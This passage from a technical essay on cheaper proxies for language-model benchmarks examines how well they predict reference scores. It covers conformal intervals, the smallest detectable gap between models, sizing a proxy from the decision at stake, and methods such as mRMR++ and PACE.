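| Zeng and Papailiopoulos's own | 4.63 | 10.04 | 54% |
| HELM | 2.87 | 4.12 | 30% |
| Every Eval Ever | 2.89 | 7.00 | 59% |

The constant is each benchmark's mean in the first row and its median in the others. BenchPress looks most accurate on HELM, but it also improves least over the constant there. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that a benchmark's scores are easier to predict when they vary less across models.

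Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, tested the same kind of table completion under harder conditions. They excluded every other model from the target model's developer and computed the known scores from only half of each task's questions. The mean absolute error was 10.5 points on 18 HELM tasks and 9.6 points on 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever. With only ten models and a fifth of the tasks observed, the errors rose to 20.8 and 14.4 points. A mean is more sensitive to large errors than a median, which probably explains part of the gap from BenchPress's own results. Excluding the developer's other models may explain less of it, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos found no clear effect when they did the same.

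BenchPress's rankings are more useful than its scores for many purposes. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared pairs of models on the same benchmark, with at least one score in each pair predicted.

| Minimum gap in true scores | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.8% |
| 1 point | 86.3% |
| 2 points | 88.0% |
| 5 points | 92.1% |

About 77% of the pairs were at least five points apart, so accuracy on the closer pairs must be much lower than 83.8%. Treating the figures as simple averages over pairs gives an estimate of 56%, but this is only rough because they are medians over benchmarks. BenchPress was also less reliable at the top, where it recovered 72.4% of the models in a benchmark's true top tenth.

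To test predictions for new releases, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 models, each from the scores of models released earlier and a few of its own. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. These figures exaggerate the improvement because they count each known score as a prediction with zero error. For example, Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores in the table, so with ten known, its median error of 0.5 points is the smallest of the 11 real errors. This problem least affects the three models with more than 60 scores, whose median errors with ten known scores were 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points.

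### Do the stated intervals cover the truth?

A predicted score is more useful with an interval around it. *Conformal prediction* builds one from past errors. The builder predicts the scores of $K$ models that were not used to fit the formula and sorts the absolute errors from smallest to largest. The 90% interval for a new model is its predicted score plus or minus the error at position $\lceil 0.9(K+1) \rceil$ in that list. If the new model is a random draw from the same population as the $K$ models, the interval contains its true score at least 90% of the time on average. The method needs at least nine models, because with fewer the required position is past the end of the list.

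BenchPress adds a step that makes the intervals narrower for easy predictions. A small neural network estimates the likely error of each prediction, and the width of the interval is proportional to that estimate. The network's inputs include how much 15 alternative predictions disagree, how many scores the model and the benchmark already have, and how closely other models and benchmarks track them.

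Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the estimates by keeping only the predictions that the network rated safest. The median error was 3.10 points for the safest 60% and 1.83 for the safest 20%, so the network identifies the more accurate predictions. It may do this partly by choosing benchmarks on which all models score alike, because the spread of scores is one of its inputs. Comparing BenchPress with a constant prediction on the same 20% of cells would show whether it does.

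They tested coverage in a separate experiment on 23 benchmarks with at least 30 known scores each. They hid ten scores per benchmark, revealed between five and 20 of the others, and built 80% intervals from the errors on the remaining 22 benchmarks. Between 79.8% and 80.0% of the hidden scores fell inside the intervals. Overall coverage ends up near the target almost automatically when each benchmark is tested in turn with interval widths set by the others, so this close agreement is less impressive than it looks. The intervals were also wide, at 32 points with five revealed scores and 23 points with 20. In the main experiment, the 90% intervals were about 27 points wide.

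To check intervals independently, an evaluator counts how many held-out models have a true score inside. If the intervals claim a coverage of $c$, the observed share has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{K}}.$$

If 90% intervals are accurate, they should contain the scores of about 12.6 of 14 models on average. Even then, 11 or fewer would fall inside about 16% of the time, so a result of 11 is only weak evidence that the intervals are too narrow. With 200 independent models, the same 79% coverage would be more than five standard errors too low. Adding predictions for the same few models is no substitute for adding models, because all of one unusual model's scores can fall outside their intervals.

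The evaluator should also measure coverage separately for strong and weak models. If the intervals cover 95% of 90 ordinary models but only 60% of the ten strongest, overall coverage is still 91.5%, even though the intervals fail for the models that matter most at a safety threshold. This could happen in practice because a conformal interval built from weaker models' errors would be too narrow for the much larger errors that Zhang and colleagues found on stronger models.

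The width of the intervals also matters, because an interval from 0 to 100 always contains the true score. A constant is again the natural baseline, here an interval around the benchmark's average score with the same claimed coverage. If the proxy's intervals are no narrower than this one, its predictions do not help narrow down the reference score.

If the intervals have reliable coverage, an evaluator can pass a model whose whole interval lies above the threshold, fail one whose whole interval lies below it, and run the reference evaluation on the rest. With intervals 27 points wide and a threshold of 0.70, every model with a predicted score between 0.565 and 0.835 would still need the reference evaluation.

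## How small a difference between models can the proxy detect?

Two models rarely get exactly the same score, so a proxy almost always puts one ahead. How far to trust that order depends on the size of the gap between the models and on how much the gap would vary by chance. *Discrimination* is the ratio of the two:

$$\text{discrimination} = \frac{|\Delta|}{\text{SE}(\Delta)}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true gap between the two models on the proxy, meaning the average over many runs and many equally good sets of items, and $\text{SE}(\Delta)$ is the standard error of the measured gap. If the noise is roughly normal, the ratio $\Delta/\text{SE}(\Delta)$ determines how often the better model scores higher. This happens 50% of the time at a ratio of 0, 80% at 0.84, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2.

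### Why a wide spread is no proof

Suppose models A and B have true scores of 0.54 and 0.50 on a proxy, and the noise in the gap between them is 4 points. The gap is also 4 points, so discrimination is 1. If the proxy's builder replaces every score $s$ with $0.5 + 3(s - 0.5)$, the gap grows to 12 points and the spread ratio triples. But the noise also grows to 12 points, so discrimination is still 1, and the order of the models in each run is unchanged.

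Zhu and colleagues use the spread ratio to measure how well a proxy separates models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro built a proxy for SWE-bench Verified with a spread ratio of 3.9, the highest of the ten they tested, but its rank correlation with the reference was -0.19.

Choosing items that widen the gaps between models can help only if the gaps grow by a larger factor than the noise. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) selects 100-item subsets that separate neighbouring models more widely than the full benchmark does. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the separation was 6.06 times as wide, and the subset kept the ranking of the models tested. However, if a benchmark has 4,000 items, a gap measured on 100 of them is at least about 6.3 times as noisy as one measured on all of them, and noisier still if the models disagree more often on the chosen items. A sixfold increase in the gaps would not quite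 make up for using fewer items in that case.

### The noise when two models answer the same items

When two models take the same pass-or-fail items, each item has one of three outcomes. It counts +1 if only A succeeds, -1 if only B succeeds, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. Let $d$ be the share of items on which exactly one model succeeds. The outcomes average $\Delta$ and their squares average $d$, so the variance of one outcome is $d - \Delta^2$. With $n$ independent items,

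$$\text{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose A alone solves 55 of 500 items and B alone solves 45. Then $d$ is 0.2, the gap is 2 points and the noise is also 2 points. If those are the true values, a new set of 500 items would put A ahead only 84% of the time. The number of items needed to order the pair correctly 80% of the time is

$$n = \frac{0.84^2\,(d-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2} = \frac{0.84^2 \times 0.1996}{0.0004} \approx 350.$$

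This counts a tie as half right. If ties count as errors, the number rises to about 400.

A $d$ of 0.2 is typical of models that score around 0.7. Two such models would disagree on 42% of items if their successes were independent, but they disagree on fewer because models tend to fail the same items. Wang's rule of thumb for the noise between two models implies a $d$ of about $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is their score, which gives 0.21 at a score of 0.7 and 0.09 at a score of 0.9.

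Versions of one system disagree less often, which reduces the noise but also limits the gap. The gap can't exceed the disagreement rate $d$, which it reaches only if one model wins every disagreement. *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of routing decisions, has 322 items, and pairs of its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of them on average. *PolyRoute* calculates that the smallest gap a test at the 1% significance level would detect 80% of the time is 3.6 points. A typical pair among the five could reach that only if one system won every disagreement, and the largest gap among them was 2.8 points.

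Averaging several runs removes part of the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the gap when each model answers every item $K$ times:

$$\text{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/K}{n}}.$$

The term $\omega^2$ is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' chances of success, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the models' prediction variances. In Miller's example with 198 items, using ten runs instead of one reduces the smallest gap that a significance test would usually detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to 6.6, so detecting a smaller gap would require more items.

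When AI judges grade the answers, different judges may favour different models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats this favouritism as a source of variance that shrinks with more judges but not with more items. If it has a standard deviation of 2 points and there is only one judge, the smallest detectable difference is at least $1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 2$, or about 5.5 points, however many items the proxy has.

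These formulas cover chance errors in the gap between models on the proxy. If the proxy is a random subset of the reference, its gap equals the reference gap on average. A proxy made of new tasks may rank the wrong model higher on average, and adding items then makes that wrong ranking more consistent.

### Items that add cost and no information

An item that both models pass, or both fail, adds nothing to the difference between them. Suppose every model gets the same result on 200 of the 500 items in the example. Without those items, A leads by 10 out of 300, or 3.3 points, and the noise is also 3.3 points, so discrimination is still 1. The evaluation costs 40% less if all items cost the same. The gaps between all the models widen by two thirds, but the proxy separates them no better.

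*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) used 200 questions to compare two ways of choosing which video frames a model sees. Only the first method was right on 18 questions, and only the second was right on 17. On the other 165, both were right or both were wrong, so those questions didn't help show which method was better. With 200 questions and this rate of disagreement, the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.3 percentage points. Finding "no significant difference" was therefore very weak evidence that the methods were equally good.

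Items that nearly every model passes or fails are not much better. Ndzomga's rule of keeping tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% comes from a standard formula in item response theory. If a model passes an item with probability $p$, a small increase $\delta$ in its ability raises that probability by about $p(1-p)\delta$. Two models of nearly equal ability disagree on the item with probability of about $2p(1-p)$. The squared gap divided by the variance is then

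$$\frac{\left(p(1-p)\delta\right)^2}{2p(1-p)} = \frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{2}.$$

An item provides the most information at a pass rate of 50%, half as much at about 15% or 85%, and about a fifth as much at 5% or 95%.

The pass rate that matters is the one among the models being compared, so a builder should recheck the choice of items when stronger models arrive. An item that every older model failed may separate the two best new models. Items that every model passes can also help detect when an update has broken something.

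Difficulty doesn't make up for a small number of items. Wang suggests that people may accept agent benchmarks with fewer than 100 tasks because nobody can solve such tasks by guessing. A single success can be convincing if the task is a famous open problem. But Wang argues that the usual statistical standards apply once models solve some tasks and fail others.

### The agreement curve and MDAD

Gregory Yauney, Shahzaib Warraich and Swabha Swayamdipta measured discrimination directly in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025). They sorted pairs of models by their gap on the full benchmark, using bins half a point wide. For each bin $B$, they calculated how often a small subset put the better model ahead:

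$$\text{agreement}(B) = \Pr\left(\hat{r}_A > \hat{r}_B \mid r_A - r_B \in B\right),$$

where A is the model with the higher full score. Ties count as errors. Plotting agreement against the gap gives an *agreement curve*, which rises as the models get further apart. The *minimum detectable ability difference*, or MDAD, is the centre of the lowest bin in which agreement reaches 80%. A lower MDAD is better.

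They used stored results on four question-and-answer benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Content | Items | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 10,631 | 366 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 12,032 | 447 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning tasks | 5,761 | 409 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 448 | 420 |

In each of 50 trials, the study split the items into halves and selected between 10 and 1,000 items from one half (at most 200 for GPQA). In the main experiments, 300 source models guided the selection, and the pairs of models came from 50 others. The study compared two kinds of random sampling with four cleverer methods, including Anchor Points, which picks one item from each group of similar items, and tinyBenchmarks, which forms its groups using item response theory.

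With 10 items, no method reliably ordered models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. The limit was about 3 points on MMLU and 6 points on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA. Anchor Points achieved these limits, and most other methods needed much larger differences. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed a difference of 12.5 points and random sampling needed 20. For models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no method chose the better model more than 65% of the time with 10 items, but many did so more than 90% of the time with 500.

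With about 250 items or more, random sampling was competitive with the other methods, and every method had an MDAD of 2 points or less. On GPQA, 200 items were enough. Adding source models improved the results less than adding even a few items did. The next table gives MDADs, in points, from a longer experiment on MMLU-Pro with 100 trials. The last row applies the paired formula to models that score 35%, near the middle of the range, with $d = p(1-p)$ and ties counted as errors.

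| Method | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 6.6 ± 0.9 | 4.4 ± 0.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 5.2 ± 0.8 | 3.7 ± 0.6 |
| Anchor Points | 4.1 ± 1.2 | 3.7 ± 0.9 |
| Formula for random sampling | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The formula predicts the random-sampling results almost exactly, so someone planning a random subset can estimate its MDAD without evaluating hundreds of models. A subset chosen deliberately rather than at random still needs a direct test.

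MDAD contains information that a rank correlation lacks. With 10 items, Anchor Points had a tau of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, but an MDAD of 6 points on both. Scores ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard and only from 21% to 45% on GPQA, so many more pairs of models on GPQA were too close to separate. Conversely, on MMLU-Pro with 10 items, tinyBenchmarks and random sampling had the same tau, but random sampling had a much higher MDAD.

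For a developer choosing among similar models, the most relevant test covered 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters. Most of them scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method had an MDAD of at least 5 points, and 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. Yauney and colleagues conclude that subsets this small are unlikely to preserve those comparisons. A subset may still order many of these pairs correctly, because agreement below 80% can be well above 50%. With 1,000 items, most methods had an MDAD of 2 points, which still left 21% of the pairs too close to order reliably.

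The best model in such a group is easier to rank than an average one. With 25 items, two thirds of the best model's comparisons involved gaps above the MDAD, compared with one third for a mid-ranked model. A small proxy can therefore identify a clear leader but still rank the models behind it in the wrong order.

Yauney and colleagues also tested whether the subsets predicted the order of models on new items from the other half of each benchmark. When they selected items from a whole benchmark, MDAD rose by at most half a point, except on the much smaller GPQA, where it rose more. When they built a separate subset for each subject in MMLU-Pro, MDAD rose by an average of 0.37 points for Anchor Points and 1.07 to 1.18 points for the other methods.

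Overfitting can't explain most of that increase, because random sampling, which fits nothing to the data, had an increase of 1.18 points. A more likely cause is that a subset shares items with the half it was drawn from but not with the new half. Even with the increase, subsets of 100 items had an MDAD of at most 5 points on new items. A third of the pairs among models with 6 to 8 billion parameters differed by less than that, compared with only 7% of the pairs made up of a small model and one with about 70 billion parameters.

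With few pairs, MDAD can make a proxy look too good, because it takes the *lowest* bin that reaches 80%, and a single bin can reach that by chance. This may be why, in five of the six combinations of method and size in the longer experiment, the estimate was higher after 100 trials than after 10. For Anchor Points with 50 items, it rose from 2.9 points to 4.1. A builder with ten models has only 45 pairs, which averages less than one per bin if the gaps range over 25 points. With so few models, the paired formula or a smooth curve through all the pairs is safer than using the first bin that reaches 80%.

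### The signal-to-noise ratio

Language model developers often use a small model as a stand-in for a large one. To choose between two sets of training data, for example, they train a small model on each and assume that the winner would also win at full size. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, of the Allen Institute for AI, looked for a property of benchmarks that predicts when this works. Their *signal* is the gap between the best and worst models, and their *noise* is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few training checkpoints. They divide each by the corresponding average score:

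$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|r_j - r_k|\,/\,\bar{r}}{\text{SD}(\text{last checkpoints})\,/\,\bar{c}},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average over models and $\bar{c}$ the average over checkpoints. Multiplying every score by three leaves the ratio unchanged, so it avoids the main fault of the spread ratio.

One study used existing models of several sizes, which an earlier project had trained on 25 datasets, to measure how often small models ranked two datasets in the same order as models with a billion parameters. Across benchmarks, this pairwise accuracy correlated at 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

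The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) also helped improve benchmarks. Using only 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects gave a higher ratio than using the full set and raised pairwise accuracy by 2.6 points. Replacing right-or-wrong marks with *bits per byte*, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model's predictions, relative to the answer's length, produced larger gains. The table's SNR columns describe billion-parameter models. Its accuracy columns show how often models with 150 million parameters ranked two datasets in the same order as those larger models.

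| Benchmark | SNR, usual score | SNR, bits per byte | Accuracy, usual score | Accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 60% | 62% |

Models this small solve almost none of the mathematics problems, so their usual scores are mostly noise, whereas the probability they assign to the correct answer improves gradually. SQuAD had a high ratio and clearly separated the billion-parameter models, but the smaller models often ranked the datasets in a different order, so a high ratio does not guarantee that a proxy preserves the ranking. Bits per byte requires access to the model's probabilities and a fixed correct answer, which rules it out for many commercial models and most agent tasks.

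The Allen Institute used the ratio when it developed its next family of models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the team replaced 1,000-item subsets with full benchmarks where it could. It also dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no.

The ratio has two drawbacks for a proxy builder. The signal depends only on the two most extreme models, so a single very weak model can raise it without making close competitors easier to separate. The noise is measured across checkpoints that all answer the same items, so it excludes data noise. A 50-item benchmark and a 5,000-item benchmark could therefore have similar ratios, even though the smaller one predicts performance on new items much less reliably.

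### Separability with confidence

A simpler measure is the share of model pairs that a benchmark can tell apart. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, introduced *separability with confidence* along with Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult user prompts with an AI judge. They computed a 95% bootstrap interval $I_m$ for each model's score and counted the pairs whose intervals don't overlap:

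$$\text{separability} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } I_m \cap I_n = \varnothing}{K(K-1)/2}.$$

The reference was Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on votes from human users. On 20 leading models of early 2024, the older benchmark MT-Bench had a rho of 0.90 with that ranking but separated only 22.6% of model pairs. Arena-Hard-Auto had a rho of 0.93 and separated 87.4%. Although the correlations are almost the same, Arena-Hard-Auto would have been far more useful to a developer comparing similar models.

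Separability ignores whether the order is right, so Li and colleagues added a second measure. It gives a pair of models 1 point if the proxy and Chatbot Arena separate them in the same order, -1 if they separate them in opposite orders, and 0 if either can't separate them. Arena-Hard-Auto scored 90.9% and MT-Bench 26.6%. The measure is defined as an average over all pairs, but these figures can't be, because each exceeds the share of pairs that its benchmark separates. They may cover only the pairs that Chatbot Arena separates.

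*EffiEval* (2025) used separability to compare ways of choosing 100 items and based the intervals on 50 repetitions of the sampling. This favors methods that choose similar items every time. A method that always chose the same 100 items would have no variation between repetitions, so it would appear to separate every pair of models whose scores differ.

Checking whether intervals overlap also ignores that the models were tested on the same items. If two scores have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.9 standard errors, but by Wang's rule a paired test needs a gap of only about 2. Testing many pairs offsets this advantage because each test must then meet a stricter threshold. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy with about 136 items, compared 28 models both ways. Non-overlapping intervals separated 155 of the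 378 pairs, and paired tests corrected for multiple comparisons separated 154. Neither method separated any two of the five best models served through an API, although their scores ranged from 82.2% to 92.7%.

Even a large reference evaluation can fail to separate models with close scores. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, cites an analysis of the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified, whose scores span 8.8 points. Paired tests could not separate the entries in any of the 29 neighbouring pairs, which are 0.3 points apart on average. The order of these entries may be largely luck, and a proxy with 50 items has no realistic chance of reproducing it.

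### Choosing the size from the decision

The right size for a proxy depends on the smallest difference between models that it needs to detect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends setting this to the smallest change that would alter the decision, rather than the improvement the team hopes to report. A team that would adopt a new model only for a gain of at least 5 points doesn't need a proxy that can detect a 1-point gain.

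The table gives the number of items needed when $d = 0.2$ and each model is run once. The last column gives the number needed for a test at the 5% significance level to detect the gap 80% of the time.

| True gap | Right order 80% of the time | Right order 95% of the time | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,420 | 5,410 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 350 | 1,350 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 160 | 600 | 1,740 |
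| 5 points | 56 | 210 | 620 |

Halving the gap between two models roughly quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. Requiring statistical significance takes about 11 times as many items as getting the order right 80% of the time. The weaker standard is reasonable if the team has to choose one of two equally priced models anyway and a mistake would do little harm. The stronger standard is more suitable if switching models is expensive or the result is for publication.

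A user can size a proxy in four steps:

1. Decide on the smallest reference gap that would change the decision, and convert it to the proxy's scale. If the proxy halves all gaps, a 3-point gap becomes 1.5 points, and ordering the models correctly 80% of the time takes about 630 items instead of 160.
2. Estimate $d$ by running two similar models on a pilot set, or use $p(1-p)$. A pilot is imprecise, so it is wise to plan for a higher value. If two models disagree on 20 of 100 pilot items, the true share could be nearly 0.3.
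3. Choose how often the order must be right and calculate $n$. If related items come in groups, such as several questions about one document, they contain less information than the same number of independent items, so $n$ should be larger.
4. Compare the cost with that of the reference. If the proxy would need almost as many items, the saving may not justify it.

*Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) recommends committing to these numbers before the evaluation starts. Otherwise a team can look at the results and then choose a standard that the results meet.

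Showing that two models are equally good is a different goal from detecting a difference, and it often takes more items than people expect. A developer who compresses a model to make it cheaper to run may want evidence that its score has changed by less than 2 points. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates that this typically takes 1,855 items, even if the true change is zero, and that a 1-point margin takes 7,420. For GPQA, a 2-point margin takes 749 items, more than the 448 in the version Yauney and colleagues used.

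When a proxy has too few items to detect a small gap between models, a team can still act on larger ones. With 160 items and a $d$ of 0.2, a measured lead of 10 points is nearly three standard errors and is probably real. A lead of 2 points is only about half a standard error, so it is sensible to treat the models as tied on the proxy. The team can then choose on price or speed, or run both models on the reference if a 2-point difference would change the decision and the reference is large enough to detect it.

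## What must a proxy beat to be worth using?

Whether a proxy's fidelity is good enough depends on what else the same money would buy, such as a random subset of the reference benchmark. Suppose a set of 50 new agent tasks costs $20 per model and correctly orders two models that are 5 points apart 75% of the time. At $1.19 per item, $20 would also pay for about 17 random items from SWE-bench Verified. By the paired formula, with a disagreement rate of 0.2, they would order the models correctly about 68% of the time, so the new tasks are the better buy. If the new tasks cost $60 per model, the same money would pay for about 50 random items, which would be right about 79% of the time. The random subset would then be the better choice, and it takes no effort to design.

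### Baselines at equal cost

| Baseline | What it requires | What it means if the proxy does better |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset of the reference | Nothing beyond the reference's items | The proxy is worth more than reference items at the same price |
| Random subset with a fitted regression | Reference results for source models | The choice of items helps, as well as the formula |
| Best existing general benchmark | Scores that others have often published | The proxy measures more than general ability |

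The random subset is the most important of these baselines. It needs no source models and is hard to beat when it is large. Yauney and colleagues found random sampling competitive from about 250 items. The second baseline matters because builders often change the items and the formula together, then attribute the gain to the items. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that most of the gain came from the formula.

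Scores on a general benchmark may be available for free, because developers publish many scores when they release a model. General ability alone can make two benchmarks correlate strongly, so a proxy builder has to show that the proxy beats the best single predictor, chosen using only source models. If the proxy predicts scores, it also has to beat a constant prediction.

### Item selection plus regression

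Bowyer and colleagues argue that shortening a benchmark is an old statistical problem, that of selecting features and fitting a regression to them. The features are the benchmark's items, and the regression predicts the full score. Their method, mRMR++, uses a standard technique for each step.

The selection step is *minimum redundancy maximum relevance*, or mRMR. It relies on *mutual information*, written $I(X,Y)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero if the two are independent. An item is relevant if the source models' marks on it, $X_i$, are informative about their full scores, $Y$. It is redundant if its marks are informative about those on items already in the subset $\mathcal{C}$. The algorithm starts with the most relevant item and then repeatedly adds the one with the highest ratio

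$$g(i) = \frac{I(X_i, Y)}{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{C}} I(X_j, X_i)}.$$

An item with a relevance of 0.40 and an average redundancy of 0.40 has a ratio of 1. An item with a relevance of 0.30 and an average redundancy of 0.10 has a ratio of 3, so it goes in first. It is less relevant, but it adds more new information.

The prediction step has to cope with having more items than models. With 50 items and 30 source models, infinitely many sets of weights fit the 30 scores perfectly. *Ridge regression* picks one by penalising large weights. It minimises

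$$\sum_m \left(r_m - w_0 - \sum_i w_i s_{m,i}\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2,$$

and Bowyer and colleagues choose the penalty $\lambda$ by leaving out one source model at a time.

*Kernel ridge regression* also lets pairs of items count, so that solving two particular items together can be worth more or less than the sum of solving each. Fifty items form 1,225 pairs, but the method needs only one weight per source model. It compares any two models $a$ and $b$ by

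$$\kappa(a,b) = \left(1 + \sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}} s_{a,i}\,s_{b,i}\right)^2.$$

When items are marked pass or fail, the sum is the number of selected items that both models solved. The predicted score is a weighted sum of the $\kappa$ values between the new model and each source model.

For pass-or-fail items, Bowyer and colleagues used stored results for 448 models on the seven benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard and for about 80 models on six HELM benchmarks. They tried 15, 30 and 50 source models, subsets of 5%, 10% and 15% of the items, and five random splits of the models, drawing the source models evenly from across the range of scores. The table covers the seven leaderboard benchmarks with 30 source models and 10% of the items. In the last two columns, the source models come instead from the weakest half, and the test models are the strongest 30%.

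| Method | Error, similar models | Tau, similar models | Error, stronger models | Tau, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset, plain average | 2.80 | 0.770 | 3.12 | 0.758 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge | 1.93 | 0.776 | 10.46 | 0.462 |
| mRMR, ridge | 1.79 | 0.823 | 11.35 | 0.393 |
| mRMR, kernel ridge (mRMR++) | 1.54 | 0.835 | 10.54 | 0.511 |
| Anchor Points | 3.77 | 0.744 | 9.04 | 0.687 |
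| GP-IRT | 1.85 | 0.796 | 3.67 | 0.731 |
| AIPW | 2.38 | 0.770 | 2.89 | 0.767 |

On similar models, mRMR++ nearly halves the error of a random subset of the same size and lowers the share of reversed pairs from 11.5% to 8.2%. The method in the second row, which is the closest to a random subset with a regression, achieves about two thirds of that reduction in error but almost none of the improvement in ranking. Someone who only wants to rank models therefore gains little from regression unless they also choose the items well.

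mRMR++ still had an advantage when the researchers held out whole model families, such as Qwen or Llama. In that test, its error on six of the benchmarks was 1.50 points, compared with 2.68 for the random subset.

With stronger test models, the error of mRMR++ rose to 10.5 points, and it put 24% of pairs in the wrong order, twice the random subset's 12%. Choosing source models from the weakest 70% instead of the weakest half still left an error of 7.6 points. The misordering is a more serious problem than the large errors found earlier on stronger models, because a formula that only shrank the gaps between models would keep their order. One likely reason is that mRMR tends to select items of medium difficulty for the source models, and much stronger models pass nearly all of them.

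Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their subsets for models much better or worse than the source models, because mRMR++ overrates weak models and underrates strong ones even in the tests on similar models. They designed the method for tasks such as following a training run, where each new model resembles the previous ones.

mRMR also had no clear advantage in some settings. With very few source models, GP-IRT had lower errors. On text summaries, where each item has a graded score, mRMR did not consistently beat searching through random subsets. On programming tests that count a success if any of several attempts works, Anchor Points with a fitted regression did best at the two larger subset sizes.

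All the methods in the table run 10% of the items on a new model, but all except the random subset first require thirty full runs of the source models. Those runs evaluate as many items as 300 runs of the subset. The methods therefore require equal work only for someone who already has the source models' results, such as a leaderboard maintainer.

### PACE and its four references

Song and colleagues make a bolder substitution, since none of PACE's items comes from the reference. They predict four agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal, GAIA and SWT-Bench, which asks agents to write tests that expose a bug. The candidates are about 44,000 items from 19 benchmarks that involve no agent, covering skills such as planning, following instructions and reading images. For each reference, PACE is built in four steps:

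1. Correlate the source models' marks on each candidate item with their reference scores. The absolute value of Spearman's rho, $|\rho_i|$, is the item's relevance.
2. Extract the main patterns in the models' results on all the candidates, and compute each item's *leverage* $h_i$, which measures how much it contributes to those patterns.
3. Fill part of a 100-item budget with the items that have the highest $|\rho_i|$ and the rest with those that have the highest $h_i|\rho_i|$.
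4. Fit a regularised regression to each part and take a weighted average of the two predictions.

Song and colleagues tested this formula and its pairwise counterpart on 14 models, holding out one at a time.

| Reference | Mean error (points) | Rho | Pairwise accuracy | Largest possible cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% | 26% |
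| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% | 44% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% | 42% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84% | |

The last column compares PACE with predicting each model's score as the average of the other 13. It follows from the published Pearson coefficients. Predictions with a coefficient of $\rho_P$ can't have a mean squared error below $(1-\rho_P^2)\sigma_r^2$, while the average of the others has a root mean squared error of $\sigma_r K/(K-1)$. The ratio of the two root mean squared errors is therefore at least

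$$\frac{K-1}{K}\sqrt{1-\rho_P^2}.$$

For SWE-bench Verified, $\rho_P$ is 0.61 and the ratio is at least 0.74. PACE's error is smallest on this benchmark, but this is also its least impressive result, because predicting the same value every time would have done almost as well.

Other results support this. A lasso regression with a rho of 0.15 on SWE-bench Verified still had an error of only 2.82 points. OpenHands, whose public leaderboard supplied the reference scores, notes that the gap between its top model and several others on this benchmark is small. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, lists scores from a different scaffold, in which seven of PACE's 14 models score between 71.4% and 76.8%. Predicting each of these seven scores from the average of the other six gives an error of 2.1 points, the same as PACE's. This comparison favours the average, because all seven models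 are in the top ten on that list and scores across all 14 probably vary more.

PACE contains information about the order of the models, and it may also cut the error substantially on the other three references. Its pairwise accuracy needs careful interpretation, though, because every comparison is between the held-out model and one of the 13 source models, never between two new models. Eleven of the 14 models also have a close relative in the panel (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Codex, for example), and the relative stays among the source models when only one model is held out.

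It is also unclear whether the test was fully held out. Song and colleagues reselect the items and refit the regression in every fold, which is the most important safeguard. They tune the penalty, the division of the 100 items and the weights of the two predictions by "held-out validation", but they don't say whether this used only the 13 source models in each fold. If they chose the settings that worked best for the 14 held-out models, the reported errors are too low.

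They did use the held-out results to justify one design choice, fitting the formula to resampled reference scores. This raised rho on SWE-bench Verified from 0.39 to 0.67. It helped on all four references, so the benefit is probably real, but the size of the change shows how much such choices can matter with 14 models.

### The claim of 100 times lower cost

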